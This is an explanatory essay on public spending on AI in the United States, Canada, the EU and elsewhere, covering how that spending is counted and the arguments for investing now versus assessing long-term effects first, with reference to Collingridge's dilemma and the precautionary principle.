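# Government investment in AI and how well policymakers understand its long-term effects

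## Public spending on AI and the worry about it

Public investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is government money committed to developing, buying or hosting AI systems. It includes research grants to universities, contracts with software companies and discounted computing time for start-ups. Many governments justify this spending as part of sovereign AI, the policy of securing national control over the computing, data, models or companies behind the technology. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, compared with 85 in China, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

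Critics of this spending often say that the officials who approve it do not understand what AI will do over the coming decades. Several claims sit inside that complaint, and each could be true or false without the others. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. Governments commit money to AI faster than anyone studies its effects.
2. The officials who commit the money lack technical understanding of AI.
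3. AI's most important effects will take years to appear and will then be hard to reverse.
4. Public money deepens a society's commitment to AI, so a later change of course becomes harder.

The worry is that nobody in charge has examined how public spending on AI will change jobs, the distribution of power, public safety and human control of AI, yet today's officials are binding their successors to the consequences.

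The worry about uninformed spending assumes that AI's effects are hard to undo and that public money influences how far or in what form AI spreads. If the effects were easy to undo, a government could try the technology and stop if it disliked the results. If public money had no influence on AI's spread, uninformed spending would only waste money. Missing studies and untrained officials are separate problems, because even a cabinet of engineers would be guessing without good studies, while a minister with no technical background can decide well by using them.

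Such studies are usually called technology assessment, which means organised work on a technology's likely social, economic and environmental consequences, done to inform public decisions. The American budget gives a rough sense of proportion. For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million, up from about $11 million, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced AI models, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) puts federal commitments to a single programme of AI for science at more than $5 billion. The testing office looks for capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats, so its $27 million would pay for little or no study of employment or political power. Universities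 and other agencies do study those subjects, but neither figure includes their budgets.

Irreversibility is the degree to which people cannot withdraw a technology after adopting it, even if it proves harmful. Lock-in is narrower. It occurs when early adoption or funding makes one version of a technology hard to displace, even by a better one. A tax office that builds its fraud checks around one supplier's model faces lock-in, because changing supplier would mean moving data, rewriting software and retraining staff. It could still go back to human inspectors, at some expense, but only until those inspectors retire. Much of the difficulty comes from timing. A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. Writers on technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Public money seems likelier to produce lock-in than irreversibility,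 because one government's subsidy can determine whose chips and data centres a country's firms depend on, but not whether AI exists.

"Lack of understanding" can also mean different things. An official may not know how AI systems work, for instance that developers train a model on data instead of writing its rules by hand, and so cannot fully predict its behaviour. An official may not know what the spending buys, such as whether a contract covers a finished product or a trial, who keeps the data afterwards, and how soon the processors will be out of date. Or an official may not know what the technology will do over decades. Engineers can explain how the systems work, and purchasing specialists and auditors can check what the money buys. It is much less clear who could predict the long-term effects. Someone who designs AI chips may be no better than a minister at forecasting employment in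 2050, so a politician's failure to explain a neural network is weak evidence that better-informed people would have foreseen more.

Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that opened in 2025, while academia's share fell from 26% to 15%. Company witnesses know the systems and their prices well, but they also sell those systems. Independent experts are hard to hire, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit AI specialists, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*.

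### How governments pay

A grant pays for work that a researcher or company has proposed. The government usually gets knowledge in return and owes nothing more when the term ends. A contract buys a defined product or service, such as software that sorts benefit claims. American agencies can also use an "other transaction agreement", which frees both sides from many ordinary purchasing rules and suits prototypes. Stanford HAI counted 185 of these agreements for AI between 2013 and 2024, with a median value of almost $1 million, compared with 22,364 grants with a median of $304,000 and 3,347 contracts with a median of $150,000.

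Governments can also subsidise computing, either by building a supercomputer and sharing out time on it or by paying part of a firm's bill. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays up to half of a small or medium-sized company's cloud computing costs, and up to 80% if the provider is Canadian-owned (Riehl, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*). On a C$1 million bill, a company with the maximum subsidy would pay C$500,000 with a foreign provider and C$200,000 with a Canadian one. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, presents the gap as a way to create demand for infrastructure that Canadians own and govern. Supporters would call this building an industry, but it is also deliberate lock-in, in the sense that the state is paying companies to settle on one group of suppliers.

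When a state invests in a company in return for shares, the treasury gains if the company grows and loses if it fails. The government then has a financial interest in the success of a firm it may later have to regulate. Loans and tax relief are less direct forms of support. The state lends on easier terms than a bank would, or lets a company keep money it would otherwise owe in tax. Neither is a purchase, so a researcher who counts contracts will miss both.

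A defence purchase takes the form of an ordinary contract, but the buyer is the military and many of the details are secret. In the United States, the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of federal AI spending through contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024. Most of that year's grant money came from two civilian agencies, the health department (about 42%) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) (38%), which is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine.

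### Two counts of the money

Stanford HAI estimated American public spending on AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and $0.65 billion in other transaction agreements. About $5.9 billion of the total came in 2024, and 2023 and 2024 together account for more than half of it. The researchers used federal records of individual awards to add up obligations, the sums agencies had legally committed to pay, and adjusted for early cancellations. They counted each award only from the point when AI first appeared in it, so that an old software contract that added an AI component last year would not count as a decade of AI spending.

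European records are poorer. Many European agencies buy through long umbrella agreements and publish only the maximum value, not what they paid. Stanford HAI therefore counted the maximum values, which may overstate spending. It also left out grants because it lacked systematic data on them, and this omission certainly understates spending. Its total is $3.7 billion over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion for the United Kingdom, $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France. This total is not comparable with the American $20.4 billion, because more than three-quarters of the American money is grants.

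Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI compared this with the $20.4 billion in public spending to show that public spending is modest. It is, but the resulting ratio of 14 to 1 compares one year of private investment with twelve years of public spending. Against public spending in 2024 alone, the ratio is about 49 to 1. That still compares 2025 with 2024, and the public figure omits tax relief, loans and shareholdings.

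Contract figures also mean different things in different sources. AIwire's *Breaking Down Global Government Spending on AI* (2024) reports that American federal AI contracts grew from $355 million in August 2022 to $4.6 billion a year later. The $4.6 billion is more than Stanford HAI found in contracts over twelve years, probably because AIwire's figure includes the maximum that contracts could pay, while Stanford HAI's includes only the money agencies had obligated.

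The widest gap is between the Stanford count for Europe and an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compiles economic statistics. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI investment in the European Union was €257 billion in 2023, within a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. About 27% of it was public. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts that public spending at €69 billion for the year, whereas Stanford HAI found $3.7 billion over twelve years.

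The OECD team started with economy-wide totals for ten kinds of spending, rather than with AI purchases. These included research, computer hardware, software, staff training, the pay of computing specialists and the pay of university teachers. The team multiplied each total by a fraction meant to capture AI's share of it. For training, the fraction is the share of a country's patents that concern AI; for university teaching, it is the share of degree programmes that are in AI. In a hypothetical country where employers spend €1 billion on training and 3% of patents are AI patents, the method assigns €30 million to AI, whether or not any employee took a course on the subject. Skills make up 41% of the estimated AI total, data and equipment 37%, and research and development only 13%.

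Stanford HAI tried to find decisions to buy AI, while the OECD tried to estimate every resource in the economy that supports it. Both aims are reasonable, but the OECD's range reflects different choices of multiplier and is little help in judging whether so broad a definition is the right one. Fonteneau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the European Commission's research centre, also built from national accounts, of €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020. Three years of growth cannot account for a sixteenfold difference. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* compares the €257 billion with the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030 and concludes that Europe had largely met the target in 2023. It is more likely that the people who set the target were counting something narrower, since the estimate is nearly thirteen times the target.

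The narrow count is more useful for assessing the worry about uninformed officials, because it leaves out spending that no minister decided to put into AI, such as a lecturer's salary counted through a patent ratio. But it also weakens the premise that public money deepens the commitment, at least for the American industry as a whole. If the government supplies a few cents for every private dollar, AI companies would probably do much the same without it. The premise is more plausible where the state is the main customer or funder, such as in military systems and academic research, or where the government is trying to create a domestic supplier that the market has not produced.

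### Promises, budgets and payments

Announcements are harder to interpret than records of past spending. Fonteneau and colleagues warn that some published figures are actual expenditure, while others are budget allocations, multi-year plans or "soft commitments".

The American $5 billion, for example, is for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, at first without a defined budget. The White House described the sum as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The total therefore includes both cash for new work and access to things the government already owns. The Energy Department put in over $250 million for research awards, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the Defense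 Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later. Together, these sums make up about a third of the $5 billion. Partner organisations promised a further $800 million or more, some of which may be in kind; Google's $40 million consists of AI usage and cloud credits.

Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, noted that the money comes out of existing agencies and that total federal research funding is due to decline in 2027. The president's request for that year would cut the NSF's budget by 54.7%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The House Science Committee lists $655.2 million of that for AI, which is also less than in the 2025 plan. The NSF expected the share of applications it could fund to drop from 18% to 7%. Congress often rewrites such requests. If it agreed to this one, the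 United States would be shifting research money towards AI more than increasing the total. Some of the cuts would fall on the social sciences, which study how technologies affect people and rely on the NSF as a major funder.

Canada's commitment is firmer, though most of the money has yet to be spent. Its computing fund began in 2025 with C$300 million, part of a strategy worth up to C$2 billion described in *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (Government of Canada, 2024). In November 2026 ministers confirmed another C$700 million, bringing the fund to C$1 billion. The fund has so far awarded just over C$118 million to 89 companies (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). Roughly 88% is therefore still uncommitted, and the government could redirect it if an assessment justified doing so. In October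 the federal government also backed a C$7 billion funding round for Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. That month it made another C$500 million available to help businesses adopt AI and bring Canadian AI products to market (Government of Canada, 2026).

The European Union has 12 public supercomputers and is setting up 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and small companies computing time and support. It also plans up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory. Private-led consortia would build them. The EU and its member states would act as an "anchor customer", committing in advance to buy computing time, and these guaranteed payments would make it easier to raise private capital. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together,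 forecasts more than €20 billion in private capital in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Public funding could reach €10 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

Of all these schemes, the gigafactories come closest to what the critics describe. The promise of public funding is meant to attract private investment that would not otherwise be made, and once the gigafactories are built, a government that changed its mind would still be bound by contracts. The scheme has not reached that stage yet. Most of the public share will come from the EU budget that begins in 2028, and EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027. In November 2026 it moved one of its two bidding deadlines to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, as the EuroHPC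 JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. Britain, which is outside the EU, announced its own package in October 2026.

Figures for Asia are older and less certain. China has never published what its national and local governments spend on the AI plan they adopted in 2017. Much Chinese state money moves through guidance funds, which public bodies set up to attract other investors and buy stakes in favoured industries. By 2022 there were 2,107 of these funds with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, according to AIwire, but by 2023 they had raised only about half of that. They also invest in many industries besides AI. The Indian, Japanese and South Korean sums in the table below come from the same 2024 article and may have changed since. The Gulf states invest largely through state-owned funds and partnerships with foreign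 companies, such as the Emirati branch of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, so the public share is hard to isolate. Stanford HAI found only three state-backed AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa by 2025, not counting those still in planning.

| Commitment | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US grants, contracts and other agreements, 2013–24 | $20.4bn | Legally committed; the nearest thing to a record of spending |
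| European AI contracts, 2013–24 | $3.7bn | Awarded; many figures are ceilings |
| US Genesis Mission | Over $5bn | Partly budgeted for 2026; the rest depends on later budgets |
| Canadian computing fund | C$1bn | Budgeted; C$118m awarded |
| Canadian support for AI adoption and sales | C$500m | Budgeted |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10bn | Announced; mostly from the budget that starts in 2028 |
| South Korean AI plan, to 2027 | 9.4tn won ($6.9bn) | Announced, as of 2024 |
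| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25bn | Announced, as of 2024 |
| Japanese computing subsidies | ¥114.6bn ($740m) | Budgeted, as of 2024 |
| Chinese guidance funds, all industries | $1.86tn target | $940bn raised by 2023 |

Governments can still reconsider much of their newest spending on AI, and people who have examined that spending disagree about what governments should do. Some would invest now, because they expect delay to do more harm than acting on imperfect knowledge. Others want the long-term effects assessed before governments make commitments that are hard to reverse. Opponents of state funding doubt that officials can choose well among technologies, however much they learn, and would leave the investing to private capital. A fourth group accepts the spending on condition that some of it pays for governments and parliaments to employ technical staff who can judge a supplier's claims without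 the supplier's help.

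## The case for investing now

Supporters of early public investment in AI argue that delay also does harm, and that people overlook this harm because there is no record of the benefits a country never had. They can make this argument without claiming that officials can see decades ahead.

The American government has made this case in writing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as a race for global dominance and recommends public money for automated laboratories, scientific datasets and research into how AI models work. Four months later, President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days to try out a shared computing platform on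 at least one of them. The platform is meant to join the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to test hypotheses and run experiments.

The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2026). By July 2026 the department had chosen 278 projects, and the White House had published a list of challenges, from the causes of chronic disease to faster testing of nuclear weapon components.

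Four arguments support this kind of spending: companies underfund research that mostly benefits others, a country that holds back lets rivals take the lead, a country without its own AI industry must accept terms set abroad, and governments learn about AI by running it.

### Research that companies underfund

A company pays for research when it expects to profit from the results. But much of the benefit usually goes to others, such as competitors who read the published findings or customers who would have paid more than the asking price. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would bring $6 million to the company and $20 million to everyone else. The company turns it down, and society loses a net gain of $16 million. A grant of slightly more than $4 million would make the project profitable for the company.

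Chris Borges and Yutong Deng apply this reasoning to AI in *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They expect companies to neglect work such as interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), cybersecurity and privacy, because it brings any single firm little short-term return. They also argue that public research attracts private research instead of replacing it, since agencies pay for early ideas that companies later turn into products. By their count, the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 budget year, compared with the $16 billion a national commission had recommended.

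Borges and Deng give no rate of return, and the best estimates are for public research in general. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the postwar budgets of five federal agencies in *The Returns to Government R&D*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper revised in 2024. They identified large changes in research funding unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity in the years after each one. They estimated a return of 140% to 210% on non-defence research, meaning that an extra dollar of accumulated research raised annual output by $1.40 to $2.10.

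Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied the Energy Department's grants to small firms in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022). Only some states top up these grants, so similar firms receive different amounts for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas. Myers and Lanahan used those differences to estimate the effect of the extra money. They found that for every patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced three more.

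These are strong results for public research, but they are averages over many fields and years. A government deciding whether to fund AI needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve there and where that dollar would otherwise have gone. If an AI grant replaces a chemistry grant, as could happen under the proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation, the public gains only the difference between the two returns, which neither paper measures. A subsidy also achieves little if it pays for work a company would have done anyway, which is a real possibility in an industry with so much private money.

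Supporters can answer that AI is a research tool, so money spent on it could also raise the return on chemistry research. The doubling goal depends on this effect. The White House conceded that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run many more experiments, which is the reason for the automated laboratories. The spillover argument is therefore strong for laboratories, open datasets and safety research, but weak for general-purpose language models, which companies already compete to build.

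### The race with rival states

According to the rivalry argument, AI brings military and economic power, and the leading country will also set the technical standards that others follow. The Action Plan states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Under this argument, rivals will keep building AI no matter what the United States does, so American restraint would move the lead abroad without making anyone safer.

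It is less clear how much government money can achieve. TNW's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* cites Stanford's finding that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to under 3%, although private investment in the United States was 23 times China's. If private spending on that scale produced such a small lead, a few billion dollars of public money is unlikely to secure it. People who see AI development as a race will also conclude from the narrow gap that a pause of a few months could lose the lead.

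The rivalry argument also conflicts with the spillover argument, because spillovers cross borders. Myers and Lanahan estimated that 40% of the spillovers from the Energy Department's grants occurred outside the United States. The administration's web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* calls for preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but the full plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of the Genesis Mission's aims, such as finding treatments for childhood cancer, are not competitive. A new treatment would help American children even if Chinese researchers found it first.

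A deeper objection is that the race may endanger everyone in it. In a simple model of when that danger matters, two states each choose whether to race. A state that races alone gains 10 units and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each state that races also adds some probability of a disaster in which each state would lose 100 units, for instance because developers lose control of a system they built in haste.

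If that added probability is above 10 percentage points, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because the expected loss exceeds the value of the lead. If it is 4 points, each state does better by racing. Both then race, neither gets ahead, and each bears an expected loss of 8 units that they would have avoided by both holding back. Shared danger therefore refutes the rivalry argument only if the danger is large. If the danger is moderate, a state that stops alone loses, and both states would gain from an agreement that each could check.

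Supporters of the race reply that nobody can yet verify such an agreement, and that a government without advanced AI would have little to bargain with. Both points may be right, but they support spending on verification and model testing at least as much as spending on faster development. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies test advanced models for national security risks, but it does not propose limits that rivals might accept together.

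### Terms set abroad

Governments outside the United States and China worry more about dependence. If hospitals, tax offices and armies rely on AI, whoever supplies the models and the computing can raise prices, change the terms of use or cut off access. A country cannot build data centres and train engineers during a dispute, so it has to begin before it needs them. The British government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, says Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". For similar reasons, Canada pays a larger share of a company's computing bill if the provider is Canadian-owned.

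American policy gives these governments some grounds for concern. The White House wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications. Vivek Chilukuri, who helped annotate the White House's plan for the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy* (2025), sees a tension between seeking "dominance" and asking allies to rely on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about their dependence on American cloud companies, Chilukuri writes, and fear that Washington will use it as leverage, as it has in trade. Janet Egan, another annotator, recalls that the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced computing in January 2025, which angered allies. Trump withdrew the rules and began promoting American systems abroad. Allied governments had little say in either policy, though the new terms are friendlier.

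A country can spend money at home and still depend on foreign suppliers. A nationally owned data centre full of imported processors needs foreign replacements within a few years, and a smaller country that funds its own model may pay more for a worse one. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to reduce this dependence, because a government can run a downloaded copy on its own machines and the developer cannot take it back. The White House notes that many governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to the owner of a closed model.

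Advocates of sovereign AI can answer that partial control is still worth having. A foreign supplier can close a cloud account within hours, whereas processors already installed in the country will keep running. Domestic computing also lets a government decide who gets priority in an emergency and whose courts have authority over the data. These benefits probably come mostly from owning computing capacity and employing people who can run it, and much less from backing a national champion in language models.

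### Learning by running AI, and the cost of delay

Finally, supporters argue that officials who do not understand AI will learn by running it, and will not learn much from briefings. The Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (frontier systems are the most advanced ones). In response, it proposes a research programme on interpretability and control, secure sites for trying out AI systems, and a "try-first" culture in American industry. It also calls for every federal employee whose work could benefit to have access to advanced language models, with training. It gives lack of understanding as one reason hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI too slowly. Critics of public spending see the same lack of understanding as a reason for caution.

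The plan also weakens the criticism that no policymakers intend to study the consequences. It recommends a research hub at the Labor Department to publish regular analyses of AI's effect on work and to plan for a range of scenarios. In the narrower Genesis order, Trump asked for a yearly report on the platform's condition, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but nothing on employment, public safety or the distribution of power.

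An agency that runs a system learns about error rates, costs and staff complaints within months. It learns much less about effects that take ten years or that fall on people outside the agency. The lessons are also useful only if the agency can still act on them. For the military, the plan recommends that once a task has been automated successfully, the department should "permanently transition that workflow to the AI-based implementation" as quickly as practicable. If the old procedure and the people who knew it are gone, a fault discovered in the fifth year will be expensive to correct.

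Hurricane forecasting is the best measured example of what governments would lose by delaying. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives roughly an extra day to move patients or clear a coast. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. A government that had waited for studies of AI's effects over decades before using such models would have given up that accuracy.

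The example supports adopting AI promptly more clearly than it supports subsidizing it, because a private company built the model. Public money still mattered, since such weather models learn from decades of observations collected by government agencies. Forecasting is also an unusually safe area for a government to learn to use AI. Forecasters can check a storm prediction within days, humans still issue the official warning, and the center could stop using the model next season. Few of these conditions hold for a system that decides who receives disability benefits, and even fewer hold for a weapon.

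### Who depends on whom in the Genesis Mission

Governments often hope that paying for AI will give them influence over the companies that make it. In the Genesis Mission, a good deal of the support flows the other way. The Energy Department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies, laboratories and charities together. By July it included all 17 of the department's national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, which are prepaid allowances of computing time. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, lists the amounts:

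| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1bn |
| AMD | $500m |
| OpenAI | $200m |
| Anthropic, Google | $150m each |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100m each |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50m each |

The two chip designers at the top of the table account for five-eighths of the total. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Energy Department announced $159 million in new awards for Genesis projects on the same day. The companies' pledge is 15 times as large, but this comparison overstates their contribution, because a company values its credits at its own prices and spare computing time costs it less to provide. Nvidia will also spread its contribution over five years. A Chinese-language report, *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研* (杨), lists three uses for the money: computing for universities, investment in American quantum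 computing, and support for cloud companies that serve the government, so some of it will go to other businesses.

The companies have not explained in detail what they expect in return, and Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, found it unclear what they would gain from joining the research proposals. They may want future customers. When the credits run out, a laboratory that has spent two years building its methods around one company's model will find it easier to pay for that model than to start again. Google Cloud (2026) describes its Gemini for Government as a possible "AI backbone" for the department. Anthropic has offered researchers access to its model, Claude, and a team of engineers to build tools for them. That would help the researchers, but much of the knowledge of how the tools work would stay with Anthropic, which weakens the claim that governments learn by building.

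Companies also have a role in choosing projects. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for a $293 million round of Genesis funding. The 278 awards went to more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. The department publicly invited volunteers to review the proposals, which Lockwood calls highly unusual and attributes to a shortage of qualified people who were not themselves applying for funding. PYMNTS argues that the mission in effect makes today's cloud and chip companies the gatekeepers of publicly backed scientific computing.

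The government has kept some independence. In *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, the Department of Energy promises that products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should work on more than one company's hardware. The 24 organisations include direct competitors, so the department can use their rivalry to its advantage. It also holds scientific datasets that the companies want, which Trump's order describes as the largest such collection in the world. The order directs the energy secretary to set rules on who may use the data and who will own the resulting inventions. VentureBeat points out that the order does not guarantee companies access or set aside public money for training their models.

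Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, told GovCIO Media & Research that the laboratory is leasing, not buying, the new Lux supercomputer it is building with AMD. Oak Ridge's own staff operate the machine and supply the data, space, power and cooling, so they will understand it well even though the laboratory does not own it.

Control depends more on the terms of a deal than on its size. A contract lets a government demand a particular standard and withhold payment, and a shareholding may bring votes. A donation of credits gives the government no such power unless the donor agrees to conditions. The Action Plan recommends putting a condition on purchases, with agencies buying language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". That gives officials a say over what they buy, but not over how fast a company develops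 its next model or whether the company releases it.

The American government's strongest means of influence are its powers to pass laws, restrict exports, and grant or refuse the permits and federal land that data centres need, rather than its subsidies. It keeps those powers even if its scientists accept computing credits from companies, but a department whose laboratories run on a company's computing has more to lose by using them against that company. Even the Pentagon has to negotiate for access. The Action Plan recommends agreements with cloud providers to guarantee the military priority use of their computers in a national emergency.

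## The case for assessing long-term effects first

Supporters of early spending expect governments to learn from using AI and to change course if something goes wrong. People who want the effects assessed first doubt that governments will still be able to afford to change course at that point. The standard version of their argument comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England.

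### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, a society must know about them while it can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how companies designed cars and how people used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were clear, but change had become slow and expensive.

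Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because the effects depend on how people use it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs are still changing and that their effects become evident only after wide use. Meanwhile, the technology becomes harder to change because other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too.

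Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle, which *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) illustrates with electricity. Planners assume demand will grow strongly and build power stations just in case. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. The same could happen with public computing. A government that builds data centres because it forecasts high AI use has a strong incentive to subsidise users to fill them, and could then cite those users as proof that the data centres were needed.

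Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so his remedy addresses the other half of the dilemma. He argued that decision-makers should prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. This means favouring low fixed costs, several competing technologies instead of one, and many small units instead of a few large ones. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found four warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories have all four. Genus and Stirling infer that a government following Collingridge would avoid using subsidies and tax breaks to favour particular technologies.

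Flexibility costs money. For example, a hypothetical government could build one AI computing centre for €4 billion, or eight small ones in succession for €550 million each, €4.4 billion in all. If it learns after the second small centre that the programme was a mistake, it can stop there and save €2.9 billion compared with building the large one. If the programme is sound, the small centres cost €400 million more. They are the better choice if the chance of discovering a mistake at that point is above about 12%, though this threshold is somewhat higher if the delay itself does harm.

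Croy objects that Collingridge's advice requires the kind of prediction he ruled out, because nobody can say how much flexibility is worth having without some estimate of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. The 12% threshold in the example is useless to an official who cannot tell whether the real chance is 2% or 40%. Croy also notes that speed sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. He concludes, more modestly, that knowledge comes by degrees, and that a developer who has little of it should pursue several paths and make sure that some of them are easy to correct. This seems the better rule for AI, since officials in 2026 know more about it than anyone knew about cars in 1908.

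Later scholars kept the dilemma but changed many of the ideas around it. Supporters of "responsible innovation", which the EU wrote into its research funding, want researchers to explore possible effects early and involve the public while a design is still taking shape. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often quote the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's remedy. They also find gaps in his work. He wanted affected people to share power over decisions, but did not explain how to identify them or ensure they have influence. The small steps he recommended are also poorly suited to problems that demand rapid, large-scale change, such as climate change.

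Collingridge argued that bias is harder to notice when experts are unequally funded, a few authorities dominate a field, or officials keep information secret. This concern applies to AI because much of the evidence legislators hear about it comes from the companies that sell it. An assessment is therefore worth little if those companies also supply most of the assessors.

### The precautionary principle

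Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to reverse. The precautionary principle instead concerns who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, nobody may introduce a technology until its developers have shown that it will not do harm.

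Under the weak form, a government may keep funding AI and may pay for safeguards against job losses or loss of control before anyone proves that these will happen. Under the strong form, a university applying for a grant to build a general-purpose model would have to prove that the model will be harmless for decades, which nobody can do. Almost everyone who wants assessment first defends a position between the two.

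In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued against the strong form of the precautionary principle. Because delay also carries risks, he argued, a rule against taking unproven risks forbids both action and inaction, leaving officials with no permitted choice. Hurricane forecasting illustrates this objection, since refusing the AI model would leave coastal towns with worse warnings.

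The usual reply is that a government that waits a year can usually adopt the technology later, whereas one that adopts an irreversible technology cannot go back. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophe. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when such caution is rational. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if they cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option provides, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. Medical AI fails the second condition, because patients care a great deal about new treatments. Gardiner's test gives more support to caution about systems that might escape human control, though someone who expects those systems to cure most diseases would disagree.

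Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, made a deeper objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and gaining the wealth and knowledge to cope with surprises. In his view, a government that permits no trial without a guarantee against error cuts off the main source of safety. A country that kept AI out of its hospitals for ten years would have ten years' less experience of how such systems fail.

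Trial and error works if the errors are visible, limited in scale and possible to correct. Collingridge would have agreed with much of what Wildavsky wrote, since he also wanted societies to learn from mistakes, as long as the mistakes were small. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which AI projects allow trial and error. A state that tests a benefits chatbot in one city can learn from its failure with much less harm than if it had replaced all its benefits staff at once.

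### Assessment in a budget

A government can build these ideas into an ordinary spending programme. Suppose a ministry plans to spend €100 million on AI to process benefit claims. It could release €10 million for a trial in two regions that keep their existing staff, and pay independent researchers €3 million to study the effects on claimants, employees and appeals. It would release another €30 million if the results were acceptable, and the last €57 million after a second review. Staged payments are common in research, but the stages usually test whether the technology works. The ministry would also need to decide in advance what harm would make it stop.

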